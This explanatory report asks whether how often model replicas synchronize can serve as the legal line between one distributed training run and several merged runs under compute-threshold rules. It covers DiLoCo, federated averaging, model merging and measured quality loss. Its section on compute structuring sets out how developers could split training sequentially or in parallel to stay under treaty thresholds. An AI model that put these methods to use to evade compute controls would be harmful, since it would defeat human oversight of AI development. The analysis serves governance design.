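# Synchronization frequency as the legal line between one distributed training run and several merged runs

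## What is a training run, and why would an agreement need to count them?

A training run is a computation in which an AI model learns from data. Lawmakers and treaty drafters have begun to attach duties to training runs above a given size, measured in arithmetic operations, and some proposals would ban such runs outright. These rules need a way to count the runs in a given piece of work. For years the count was obvious because a developer trained a model as one job in one data centre. Now developers can train copies of a model independently in separate places for a while, then average them into a single model. This could count as one run spread over several sites or as several runs merged at the end. One way to decide would be by how often the copies exchange results.

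### From parameters to FLOP

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. At the start of training the numbers are usually random, so the output is meaningless.

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. In each step, the computer takes a batch, or slice, of the training data and has the model predict something in it. A language model usually predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A forward pass through the parameters produces the prediction. A backward pass then calculates, for each parameter, how much the error would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. The list of these values is the gradient. The computer adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then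 begins the next step with a new batch.

Practitioners count the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions or multiplications of numbers with fractional parts. (FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip, is a different quantity.) A standard estimate of the total for a run is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model trains on. In the forward pass each parameter costs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass costs about twice as much, so four more. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tried the formula on Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. With about 15.6 trillion tokens, the sum is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or roughly 3.8 ×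 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed count, which includes operations that the formula leaves out, comes to 4.06 × 10^25, about 6 per cent more.

The formula doesn't depend on where the machines are or how many there are. If ten groups of chips each process a tenth of the data, their FLOP add up to what one group would have used to process all of it. The hard part is knowing which computations to add.

Developers normally split the work across many chips because no single chip could do it. The H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, has a peak speed of close to 10^15 operations per second, and real training achieves roughly 20 to 60 per cent of that. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B. At 40 per cent of peak speed, one H100 would have needed about 3,000 years.

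Developers usually split the work through data-parallel training. They place copies of the model, called replicas, on many groups of chips and give each replica a different part of the batch. Each replica computes a gradient from its part. The chips then combine the gradients and every replica makes the same update, so all of them start the next step with identical parameters. An exchange that brings replicas back to common parameters is called a synchronization, and here one happens at every step. People would generally call even a thousand replicas working this way a single run. Synchronizing at every step moves a lot of data and needs very fast links, so developers traditionally kept a run inside one cluster of chips.

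### Why the rules count arithmetic

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty to halt the development of advanced AI, written by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. They would prefer to restrict training by the capabilities of the finished system, but nobody can confidently predict those before training starts, so they use computing power as a proxy.

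Training compute has some advantages as the measure for a threshold. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and researchers have fitted this relationship to curves known as scaling laws. Erben and colleagues add that a developer can estimate the FLOP before training begins, and that an outsider such as a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design. They also point out that large amounts of compute are expensive, so a threshold mostly catches the best-funded developers.

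A compute threshold turns the proxy into a rule. The MIRI draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" (*Article 51*, as given by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk), and the model's provider must assess risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the developer must publish information about it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Training Llama 3.1 405B would be illegal under the draft treaty, while the model would be subject to the AI Act's presumption and fall below SB 53's threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty proposals and finds hard caps in four, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

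Training compute is also becoming a less reliable proxy for capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. After two more years of that trend, a model that takes 9 × 10^24 operations to train today would fit within a 10^24 cap. Capability also comes increasingly from other sources. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points to reinforcement learning, a form of training that usually follows the initial one, and to the compute that a model uses while answering. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some researchers defend compute thresholds, some reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others would accept them only alongside more direct measures. *Beyond Training* (2026) seems about right that a threshold is a useful first screen at the training stage but does little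 to govern what happens to a model afterwards.

How an agreement counts training runs matters little unless compute is a useful proxy for how dangerous a model is. If it is, its purpose suggests counting several computations as one run when combining them produces a model about as capable as a single computation of the same total size would. If the combined model is much less capable, adding up their compute overstates the danger.

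### Ten small runs or one large one

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a developer carries out ten computations of 2 × 10^23 FLOP each. Each uses a fifth of the limit, but together they use twice the limit. If the ten produce unrelated models, such as one for weather and another for translation, the developer has complied with the treaty. If they instead train ten replicas of one model, each on its own share of the data, and the developer then combines the replicas, the result may be very nearly the model that the treaty was meant to prevent. The total FLOP are the same in both cases, so whether the developer has broken the limit depends on whether the ten computations count as one run.

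The MIRI draft also has a lower threshold that makes this kind of splitting harder. Runs above 10^22 FLOP need advance approval and monitoring, so inspectors would see all ten. But a developer could instead split the same 2 × 10^24 FLOP into 250 runs of 8 × 10^21 FLOP, none of which would need approval on its own.

Hardware limits help up to a point. The draft requires registration of every "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, at an optimistic but realistic efficiency, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They rely on this slowness as a deterrent, because few people would wait two years for a model that would be out of date by then. At the same rate, 16 H100s would take about five months to reach 2 × 10^23 FLOP and four years to reach 2 × 10^24, but ten such sets running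 in parallel would reach the larger amount in five months. The drafters anticipated this and extended the definition to chips "networked to perform workloads together", but applying it still requires deciding what counts as working together.

*The Closing Window* (2026) states that training thresholds work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and if models below the threshold are harmless. Splitting a run undermines the first condition.

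The European threshold raises the same question. Erben and colleagues ask whether ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, should count as 10^26 FLOP when a developer joins them into one larger model with ten specialised parts. By default, they would count only the largest of the ten. They concede that this could let a developer hide FLOP, though they saw no evidence that anyone was doing so. Yet when a developer averages separately trained models into one set of parameters, they recommend adding up the compute that is unique to each. The two operations are not identical, but it is uncomfortable that the choice between them can change the count tenfold.

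### Compute structuring

Compute structuring is splitting or altering a computation so that a rule doesn't apply to it. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare it to breaking a large bank transfer into small ones so that none triggers a report. They also include disguise, such as making a training job look like a weather simulation, but only splitting, which comes in two forms, matters for counting runs.

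In the sequential form, the developer trains up to just below the threshold, saves the half-trained parameters, and loads them into a new job, perhaps under another account or with another cloud provider. Seferis and Fist regard this as the most straightforward option because it changes the logistics but hardly changes the training. It saves no time, because ten jobs in a row take as long as the whole run would have taken on the same chips. Because each job starts from the last one's parameters, a rule can deal with this form, at least on paper, by counting the FLOP already spent on those parameters toward the new job's total. Erben and colleagues warn, however, that continuous and multi-stage training make a discrete "training run" harder to identify, even among developers who are not trying to evade the rule.

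In the parallel form, the developer trains the pieces at the same time, each on different data, and combines them. Seferis and Fist call these disaggregated workloads, in which each cloud account hosts one worker in a larger data-parallel run and the workers periodically share their updates. This largely removes the time penalty, as the ten sets of 16 H100s show. Tracing descent doesn't help here either, because no piece is the ancestor of another while they train. If the developer combines the pieces only once, at the end, an inspector who visits the day before will find ten computations that are each within the limit. By the time the pieces become one model, all the forbidden computation has already been done.

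The parallel form has been impractical because replicas that must exchange gradients at every step need links that rented machines in different cities do not have. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report that newer algorithms reduce this exchange, often by as much as a factor of 500, which could make training possible over ordinary internet connections. They conclude that parallel structuring has become significantly more feasible, but are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. Regulators would currently have trouble noticing if someone did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the three jurisdictions it examined all rely on developers' self-reported compute figures, and that none has an independent technical check against training spread across reporting boundaries.

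Training in many places is not in itself suspicious. Kryś and colleagues separate two arrangements that policy discussions tend to confuse. In distributed training, one central entity coordinates a run across physically distant sites. Large companies already do this, partly because few places can supply enough electricity for a whole run, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way. Engineers have long used "distributed" more broadly, for any training on more than one chip, which now includes every large model. In decentralised training, a community contributes the computing power and no central entity coordinates it. Kryś and colleagues give the example of INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters trained by contributors on different continents over the ordinary internet, although they note that as of mid-2025 no training protocol was fully decentralised.

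Whether a training run has a central coordinator affects enforcement. A company that coordinates five sites knows the total and can report it, but a volunteer who lends eight chips to a decentralised project may know only their own share, and there may be no one else to ask. Both arrangements use the same low-communication methods, and a rule about how often replicas synchronize would apply to either without first establishing who is in charge.

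Such a rule would have to draw a line somewhere on a continuous range. At one end, replicas synchronize at every step, and everyone agrees that this is one run. At the other end, two teams train for months without contact and then average their models once, which looks much more like two runs and a merger. Methods such as DiLoCo, in which replicas train separately for a set number of steps, average their changes, and repeat, can in principle fall anywhere in between. A treaty might count replicas as one run if they synchronize at least once an hour, or once a week, and as separate runs otherwise. Is the time between synchronizations a usable line?

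## How does periodic weight averaging connect one run to many?

A rule based on the time between synchronizations makes sense only if data-parallel training and a late merge are versions of the same procedure, and mathematically they very nearly are. *Parallel SGD* (Zhang, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) describes a family of methods in which several workers, each a group of chips, train their own copies of a model independently and periodically average them. If the workers average after every step, the result is statistically the same as one worker training on larger batches. If they average only once, at the end, this is called one-shot averaging. The methods in between differ only in how often the workers average.

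### Local SGD and federated averaging

In the simplest training rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a worker multiplies the gradient by a small number called the step size or learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. Suppose that several workers start from the same parameters θ, and that worker i finds the gradient gᵢ. In data-parallel training they average their gradients, and all of them move to

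θ − η × (average of the gᵢ)

where η is the step size. They could instead each take the step alone, which brings worker i to θ − ηgᵢ, and average their parameters afterwards. The answer is the same, because the average of the θ − ηgᵢ is θ minus η times the average gradient.

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, built a method on this identity. Workers that average parameters instead of gradients can each take many steps before averaging. They called the method federated averaging and designed it for phones, which have slow connections and hold data that should stay on the device. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the phones, each phone trains it on its own data, and the server averages the resulting parameters, giving more weight to phones that hold more data. Federated averaging needed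 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than synchronized SGD. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*, use the name local SGD for the case where every worker takes part in every round and all of them draw on the same kind of data.

### DiLoCo step by step

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) adapted federated averaging to language models, to train one model on several clusters of chips with poor connections between them. The method uses two optimizers, which are rules that turn a gradient into a change of the parameters. The inner optimizer updates each replica, and the outer optimizer updates the shared model. The shared parameters after round t are θ(t), and round t goes as follows.

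1. Copy the shared parameters θ(t−1) to k workers, each of which has its own portion of the data.
2. Let each worker train its replica for H steps with the inner optimizer, without contact with the others. Worker i ends at θᵢ(t).
3. Compute each worker's change: Δᵢ(t) = θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t).
4. Average the changes: Δ(t) = (1/k) × (Δ₁(t) + … + Δₖ(t)).
5. Apply the outer optimizer: θ(t) = OuterOpt(θ(t−1), Δ(t)).
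6. Send θ(t) back to all the workers and begin the next round.

After T rounds each worker has taken N = T × H steps, where N counts steps, not parameters as in the FLOP formula. In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model of 150 million parameters for 128 rounds of 500 steps, or 64,000 steps per worker. With N fixed at 64,000, the workers would synchronize 64,000 times if H were 1 and merge only once if H were 64,000.

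The third step subtracts the final weights from the starting weights, rather than the reverse, because optimizers subtract gradients and this sign lets the averaged change be used as one. Douillard and colleagues call this averaged change the outer gradient. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is generally not the gradient of any function, so this part of the method is supported more by experience than by theory.

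Douillard and colleagues chose AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, as the inner optimizer. It divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. They chose SGD with Nesterov momentum as the outer optimizer, with a learning rate of 0.7 and momentum of 0.9. Momentum adds a decaying sum of earlier updates to each new one, which speeds up movement in directions that stay consistent from round to round. Plain SGD, which would have made the outer step the same as in federated averaging, did noticeably worse.

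### The two ends of the range

Douillard and colleagues state two limiting cases of DiLoCo. With H = 1 and SGD as the inner optimizer, it is data-parallel training. With T = 1 and SGD as the outer optimizer, it is "souping", or averaging the parameters of several finished models into one. Each equivalence is exact only under further conditions.

If the outer optimizer is plain SGD with learning rate α, then θ(t) = θ(t−1) − αΔ(t). When α = 1, the old parameters cancel and θ(t) is the average of the θᵢ(t), which is federated averaging with equal weights.

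When H = 1 and the inner optimizer is plain SGD, each worker's change is ηgᵢ, so the averaged change is η times the average gradient. With α = 1, the outer step is the data-parallel step above. Any other α only changes the learning rate, to αη. Nesterov momentum in the outer optimizer gives data-parallel training with Nesterov momentum, which is still an ordinary way to train one model. The choice of inner optimizer matters much more. Suppose two workers using AdamW find gradients of +3 and −1 for some parameter on their first step. Data-parallel training averages these to +1, and AdamW moves the parameter down by one step length. If each worker applies AdamW separately, AdamW divides each gradient by its own size. The first worker then moves the parameter down by one step length and the second moves it up by the same amount, so the averaged parameter doesn't change.

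At T = 1, the inner optimizer can be anything, because the equivalence concerns only how the finished replicas are combined. The outer optimizer has to be plain SGD with a learning rate of exactly 1. With a rate of 0.7, the shared model would move only 70 per cent of the way to the average. With DiLoCo's usual Nesterov settings, it would overshoot. Common implementations multiply the first update by 1 + 0.9, so the model would move 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33 times the distance to the average.

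DiLoCo as developers run it therefore comes close to both ends without reaching either. Charles and colleagues add two more differences from data-parallel training. Each replica keeps its own AdamW running averages from round to round, so a synchronization makes the parameters equal but not the optimizer states. And when they ran DiLoCo with a single replica, so that there was nothing to average, it still did slightly better than data-parallel training at every model size they tuned, because the outer optimizer acted every H steps. So H sets both how long the replicas train separately and how often the outer optimizer acts. These differences don't seem a serious obstacle to a legal line, since the pattern of exchange stays the same whichever optimizers a developer chooses. But it would be a mistake to define a single run as anything mathematically equivalent to data-parallel training, because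 DiLoCo with AdamW would fall outside that definition even at H = 1.

### Model merging as the same procedure

Most people who merge models don't think of themselves as doing distributed training. They typically start from a public model, fine-tune it (train it further on a particular task), and combine the results with other people's. *Fusing finetuned models for better pretraining* (2022) gives the simplest recipe, which is to average each parameter across n models fine-tuned from the same base. A more flexible recipe, task arithmetic, subtracts the base model's parameters from each fine-tuned model's to get a "task vector", then multiplies the sum of these vectors by a scaling factor λ and adds the result to the base.

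Tao, Mason and colleagues (2024), in *Task Arithmetic Through The Lens Of One-Shot Federated Learning*, proved that this is federated averaging with one round. The proof is only a comparison of two formulas. For k models, task arithmetic gives

θ_merged = θ_base + λ × (sum of the task vectors)

and one round of federated averaging with outer learning rate β gives

θ_merged = θ_base + (β/k) × (sum of the workers' movements away from θ_base).

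A task vector is a worker's movement away from the base, so the two formulas give the same result when β = λk. Plain averaging sets β = 1, so a hobbyist who averages ten fine-tuned models is running one round of the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues designed for phones.

Other schemes repeatedly merge fully fine-tuned models. In *ColD Fusion* (Don-Yehiya, Venezian and colleagues, 2022), each contributor downloads the current base model, fine-tunes it on a private dataset and uploads the result. A repository averages the uploads, and the average becomes the next base model. *ColD Fusion* simulated 30 such rounds with eight contributors in each, starting from RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. As a starting point for fine-tuning on 35 datasets, the final model beat the original RoBERTa by up to 2.33 points on average. A model from a single fusion gained 0.92 points. This comparison somewhat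 overstates the benefit of repeated merging, because 30 rounds also involve much more training than one.

They also ran a test closer to splitting one training job, dividing 50,000 examples from a single dataset among different numbers of contributors and merging repeatedly. Doubling the number of contributors, with half as much data for each, hardly changed the final result, but reaching it took about two more rounds.

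Douillard and colleagues place two further schemes in their own framework, as roughly DiLoCo with plain averaging for the outer step. In Branch-Train-Merge, each replica finishes fine-tuning on a task before any synchronization. In PAPA, short for population parameter averaging, up to ten replicas synchronize every few steps. Between them, these methods cover most of the range:

| Method | Training between merges | Number of merges |
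| --- | --- | --- |
| Data-parallel SGD | 1 step | one per step |
| PAPA | a few steps | many |
| DiLoCo, main experiment | 500 steps | 128 |
| ColD Fusion | a complete fine-tuning | 30 |
| Task arithmetic, souping | a complete fine-tuning | 1 |

### Why replicas drift apart

An example with one parameter shows what merging less often can do. Let worker A's data give the error ½θ², which is smallest at θ = 0, and worker B's data give the error 2(θ−1)², which is smallest at θ = 1. The gradients are θ and 4(θ−1). A model trained on both datasets should minimize the average of the two errors, which happens where the gradients add to zero: θ + 4(θ−1) = 0, so θ = 0.80.

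Take a step size of 0.1, plain SGD and plain averaging. Each step multiplies A's distance from 0 by 0.9, and each step multiplies B's distance from 1 by 0.6. If both start a round at θ, then after H steps A is at 0.9^H × θ and B is at 1 − 0.6^H × (1−θ). The process settles where the average of these equals the starting point, which is

θ = (1 − 0.6^H) / (2 − 0.9^H − 0.6^H)

For 100 steps per worker, whatever reasonable starting point they share, this gives:

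| H | Merges in 100 steps | θ at the end | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Only H = 1, where the workers synchronize at every step, finds the joint optimum, θ = 0.80. At that point A's gradient is 0.8 and B's is −0.8, so the two cancel and the model stays put. With longer gaps between synchronizations, each worker moves towards its own optimum. B's error curve is four times as steep as A's, so B nearly reaches 1 within ten steps and then barely moves, while A continues towards 0. After 100 steps both have arrived, and their average is the midpoint, 0.5. The joint optimum is closer to 1 because B's curve is steeper, but the two end points don't reflect that steepness.

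*SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) shows that when workers hold different data, federated averaging moves towards the mean of the workers' separate optima, which can differ from the true optimum. The paper calls this client drift.

Different data alone doesn't produce the effect. Zhang and colleagues show that if all the error curves are quadratic with the same curvature, averaging frequency makes no difference. If B's error had been ½(θ−1)², every value of H would have given the correct answer, 0.50.

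Drift also depends on the step size. Li and colleagues constructed a problem in which federated averaging with a constant step size η and H local steps settles at a distance from the optimum that grows with (H−1)η. They also proved that the method reaches the optimum if the step size shrinks during training, at least for error functions with a single smooth valley. In the two-worker example, a step size of 0.01 with H = 10 gives 0.78 instead of 0.60. A cutoff written only as a number of steps would therefore allow very different amounts of drift, depending on the step size. Developers normally shrink the step size during training, and drift has done much less harm in language models than the toy example suggests. Douillard and colleagues found only a mild loss of quality up to H = 1,000.

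### One merge or several

Most changes in synchronization frequency are a matter of degree. Replicas that synchronize every 500 steps, for example, drift a little further apart than those that synchronize every 400. But going from two merges to one is a change in kind, because it removes a way for information to pass between replicas.

With a single merge, worker A's training depends only on the common starting point and A's own data, so B's data affect only the final average. With two merges, A begins the second round from parameters that B's data helped to shape. A then corrects the merged model's mistakes, some of which exist only because of the merge. Later merges repeat this feedback but don't introduce anything new in kind.

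McDonald, Hall and Mann (2010), in *Distributed Training Strategies for the Structured Perceptron*, proved that averaging separately trained models can fail. A perceptron is a simple classifier that changes its parameters only when it gets an example wrong. They split four examples evenly between two workers, and each worker learns to classify its own pair perfectly. Some set of parameters classifies all four correctly, but no weighted average of the two trained models does. Giving both models some weight puts every example in the same class, and giving one model all the weight misclassifies an example from the other worker's pair. Longer training doesn't help, because neither worker has any errors left to learn from.

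McDonald and colleagues then let the workers restart from the average after each pass through their data. The merged model makes errors on examples that the workers had already learned to classify correctly, so the workers have something to correct. They proved that with equal weights this always ends in a model that classifies every example correctly, if one exists. In an experiment on finding names in news text, with the data split ten ways, repeated merging did at least as well as training on all the data in one place. A single merge did worse than both, but better than training on one tenth of the data.

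Feedback also lets workers correct for drift. In the method Karimireddy and colleagues propose, each worker estimates how its gradient differs from the average and adjusts its steps accordingly. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) describes the ideal correction, which cancels each worker's gradient at the joint optimum. In the two-worker example, this would subtract 0.8 from A's gradient and add 0.8 to B's. Both workers would then head for 0.80, and H would no longer affect where they end up. But the corrections normally start at zero and workers learn them from earlier rounds, which a developer who merges only once doesn't have.

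Two results suggest, however, that the gains from extra merges come gradually rather than all with the second one. Zhang and colleagues had 24 workers minimize the same function, (w²−1)², which has two equally good solutions, at 1 and −1, with a hump between them. Random noise sent some workers to one solution and some to the other. Merging once, after 10,000 steps, put the averaged model near the top of the hump, with an average error of 0.922, where 0 is perfect. Merging at 0.1 per cent of the steps, or about ten times, reduced the error to 0.274, and merging at 10 per cent of them reduced it to 0.011. Tao and colleagues give an error bound for problems with a single valley. One term in that bound persists after a single merge, however long the models train, but falls in proportion to the number of rounds.

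In some settings, the feedback from repeated merges adds almost nothing. *Communication-efficient SGD* (Spiridonoff, 2021) showed that when all workers share the same dataset, training with one merge can in the long run converge as fast as theory allows, given fairly mild assumptions about the error function. *Revisiting Federated Fine-Tuning* (2024) found that large models fine-tuned with one merge performed about as well as those fine-tuned with many, given the same total number of passes through the local data. Llama-13b, a 13-billion-parameter model, did slightly better with one merge. The fine-tuning result may not carry over to models trained apart for most of their development, since fine-tuning usually moves the parameters only a short way from a good common start.

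The two-worker example also shows that feedback can be present but have almost no effect. About 18 per cent of any difference in the starting point survives a round at H = 10, but only about a thousandth of one per cent survives at H = 100. A second merge after another 100 steps would therefore give 0.50 again. ColD Fusion, by contrast, kept improving over several rounds even though every contributor finished fine-tuning each time, probably because a large network has many good solutions and fine-tuning reaches one near the starting point.

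So the number of merges is a poor guide to the quality of the resulting model, but it does affect how much compute a rule counts against each replica. The rule against sequential splitting, which carries spent FLOP forward, could also add up the FLOP of all the parents when replicas merge. Under that rule, if the developer with ten replicas of 2 × 10^23 FLOP each and a limit of 10^24 merges halfway through, the merged parameters carry 10 × 10^23 = 10^24 FLOP. Every replica that continues from them goes over the limit at once and finishes at 1.1 × 10^24. If the developer merges only at the end, no replica carries more than 2 × 10^23 while it trains.

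## How much quality is lost when copies synchronize less often?

In experiments with synchronization intervals of up to 2,000 steps, model quality declines slowly as the interval grows, with no sharp drop. A sharp drop would make a frequency line easy to justify, because replicas that synchronized less often than that would no longer produce what one large run produces, and there would be little reason to add up their compute. The rate of decline depends on the size of the model, the number of replicas and the outer optimizer, and the tests with the longest intervals used small models.

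### Perplexity and the first measurements

Researchers usually measure quality by how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and the evaluation loss is the average over the test text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that average. Lower is better for both measures. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/15 would have a perplexity of 15, the same as a blind guess among 15 tokens. A rise of 0.01 in the loss raises perplexity by about 1 per cent.

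Douillard and colleagues ran the first sweep of H for DiLoCo in 2023, with a model of 150 million parameters. They gave the workers different kinds of text, which should make drift worse, and tried intervals of 50, 100, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Synchronizing more often generally gave a better model, but the gains were small below 500 steps. At H = 1,000, perplexity was 2.9 per cent higher than at H = 50, with a twentieth of the communication. They chose 500 for their other experiments as a compromise between quality and communication.

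Whether quality is lost at H = 500 depends on the comparison. DiLoCo with eight workers reached a perplexity of 15.02, while data-parallel training on the same amount of data, in the same number of steps, reached 15.30, so DiLoCo lost nothing. But a single worker that used the same compute as DiLoCo, over eight times as many steps and a much longer time, reached 14.72, about 2 per cent better than DiLoCo. The first comparison is the relevant one for an evader who is short of time.

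A larger early test found a steeper decline in quality. With four replicas of a 1.1-billion-parameter model, *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) reports a perplexity 3.5 per cent higher at H = 500 (11.14) than at H = 125 (10.76), though the interval was only four times as long. However, each step in this test covered four times as much data as in the project's main experiment, so 125 steps here cover as much data as 500 there.

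### Larger models tolerate longer intervals

Charles and colleagues tested synchronization intervals (H) of 1, 5, 10, 30, 100 and 300 steps on models of several sizes. For each model, they kept the inner learning rate and batch size that worked best at H = 30 and retuned the outer learning rate for every interval. H = 1 gave the worst results, though this setting differs from ordinary data-parallel training because DiLoCo applies its outer momentum after every step. Among the other intervals, loss rose with H, but the differences were fairly small and shrank as the models grew. The best outer learning rate also rose with H, which surprised them because replicas that have drifted further apart would seem to need a smaller one. An experiment that changes H without retuning the outer learning rate may therefore overstate how much quality is lost at long intervals.

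They then trained models of 4 and 10 billion parameters at H = 30. The larger one used 200 billion tokens, or about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, just above the level at which the MIRI draft treaty would require approval. Its loss was 2.090 with data-parallel training, 2.086 with DiLoCo using two replicas, and 2.096 with DiLoCo using four. So at this size, synchronizing a thirtieth as often barely changed the loss. But the experiment used only one interval, and the finding that larger models tolerate longer intervals comes from the smaller models in the sweep.

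### The number of replicas

Adding replicas also lowers quality at a fixed interval. Charles and colleagues held total tokens constant, so each replica trained on a smaller share as the number of replicas grew. The table gives the change in loss at H = 30 compared with data-parallel training.

| Parameters | Data-parallel loss | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
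| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters. With four replicas, it is no smaller at 10 billion than at 2.4 billion, possibly because Charles and colleagues took the settings for the largest models from a scaling law instead of tuning them directly.

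In an experiment by Douillard and colleagues, perplexity improved from 16.23 with one replica to 15.02 with eight, but each replica brought its own data and compute, so eight replicas did eight times the work of one. Going from eight replicas to 64 multiplied the work by eight again and improved perplexity only to 14.96. A compute threshold adds up the FLOP of all the replicas, so the design that holds total compute fixed is more useful here.

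Even these small increases in loss can mean a lot of wasted compute, because loss falls very slowly as compute increases. Charles and colleagues found that the loss in data-parallel training is roughly proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. They trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with N². At 2.4 billion parameters, using eight replicas raised the loss by 1.1 per cent. Data-parallel training could reach the same loss with about 11 per cent fewer parameters, and hence about 20 per cent less compute. By the same calculation, using eight replicas wastes more than half of the compute at 35 million parameters.

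*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, makes a similar conversion from the same data. It estimates that going from one replica to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in replicas had the same effect, 10,000 replicas (about 8^4.4) would need 1.5^4.4, or roughly six, times the compute of a centralized run. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive. It extends a result for eight replicas to 10,000 and ignores that the penalty shrinks in larger models.

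### A formula for the lost compute

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, turned such results into a model of how much an evader's compute is really worth. The model multiplies the FLOP that the replicas perform by an efficiency η between 0 and 1. The result is the compute that a single well-connected cluster would have needed for the same quality. The part of η that depends directly on the synchronization interval is

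η_H = 1 − α × log10(H)

where α gets smaller as models get larger. For a model with 250 billion parameters, Rahman puts α at about 0.05. At H = 1 the logarithm is zero and nothing is lost. Each tenfold increase in H then costs another 5 percentage points:

| H | η_H at α = 0.05 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 |

A separate factor, η_rep, covers the loss from averaging many replicas. It ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 in Rahman's scenarios and usually matters much more than η_H. Two scenarios use the same 160-billion-parameter model and a 19-step interval, but overall efficiency is 0.60 with seven replicas and 0.37 with 34. The interval accounts for only 6 or 7 percentage points of the loss in each, and compressing the exchanged updates accounts for about one more.

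The two penalties are not really independent, however. In another of Rahman's scenarios, 16 replicas of a 91-billion-parameter model synchronize every two steps and have an efficiency of 0.82. That is far better than the seven replicas at H = 19, even though there are more than twice as many replicas, and η_H explains only a small part of the difference. The replica penalty must therefore depend on how often the replicas synchronize. This makes sense because even a thousand replicas shouldn't drift apart if they combine their gradients at every step, which is just data-parallel training. η_H alone therefore understates how much a longer interval lowers efficiency when there are many replicas.

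The data behind both factors come from models with at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 replicas. Rahman extends the results by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of replicas, so even the value of 0.05 for α is an extrapolation. The synchronization interval requires less extrapolation in the scenarios, which mostly synchronize every 2 to 61 steps. However, the last row of the table above goes beyond the language-model experiments that Rahman cites, which stop at H = 2,000.

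Rahman describes the extrapolations as typically pessimistic about what an evader could do, and the replica penalty looks high. By the conversion used above, four replicas of the 10-billion-parameter model lost about 6 per cent of their compute. If larger models lose less, it would be odd for seven replicas of a model 16 times as large to lose 40 per cent.

### Low-communication runs in practice

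Developers have trained several sizeable models this way. INTELLECT-1 was the first globally trained language model of its size, according to the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024). Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026) had 72 billion parameters and was the largest published run based on DiLoCo when Rahman wrote. Its contributors could join and leave freely, and a blockchain system scored and rewarded their work. Google's version, Decoupled DiLoCo, lets replicas continue when others fail and exchanges the model in pieces. The Decoupled DiLoCo team tested it on models of up to 9 billion parameters (*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 2026).

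| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Replicas | Interval | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 | 100 steps (38 minutes) | below Llama 2 7B |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 17 on average | 30 steps (20 minutes) | close to Llama 2 70B |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 9 billion | 141 billion | 8 | 24 steps for each piece | level with data-parallel training |

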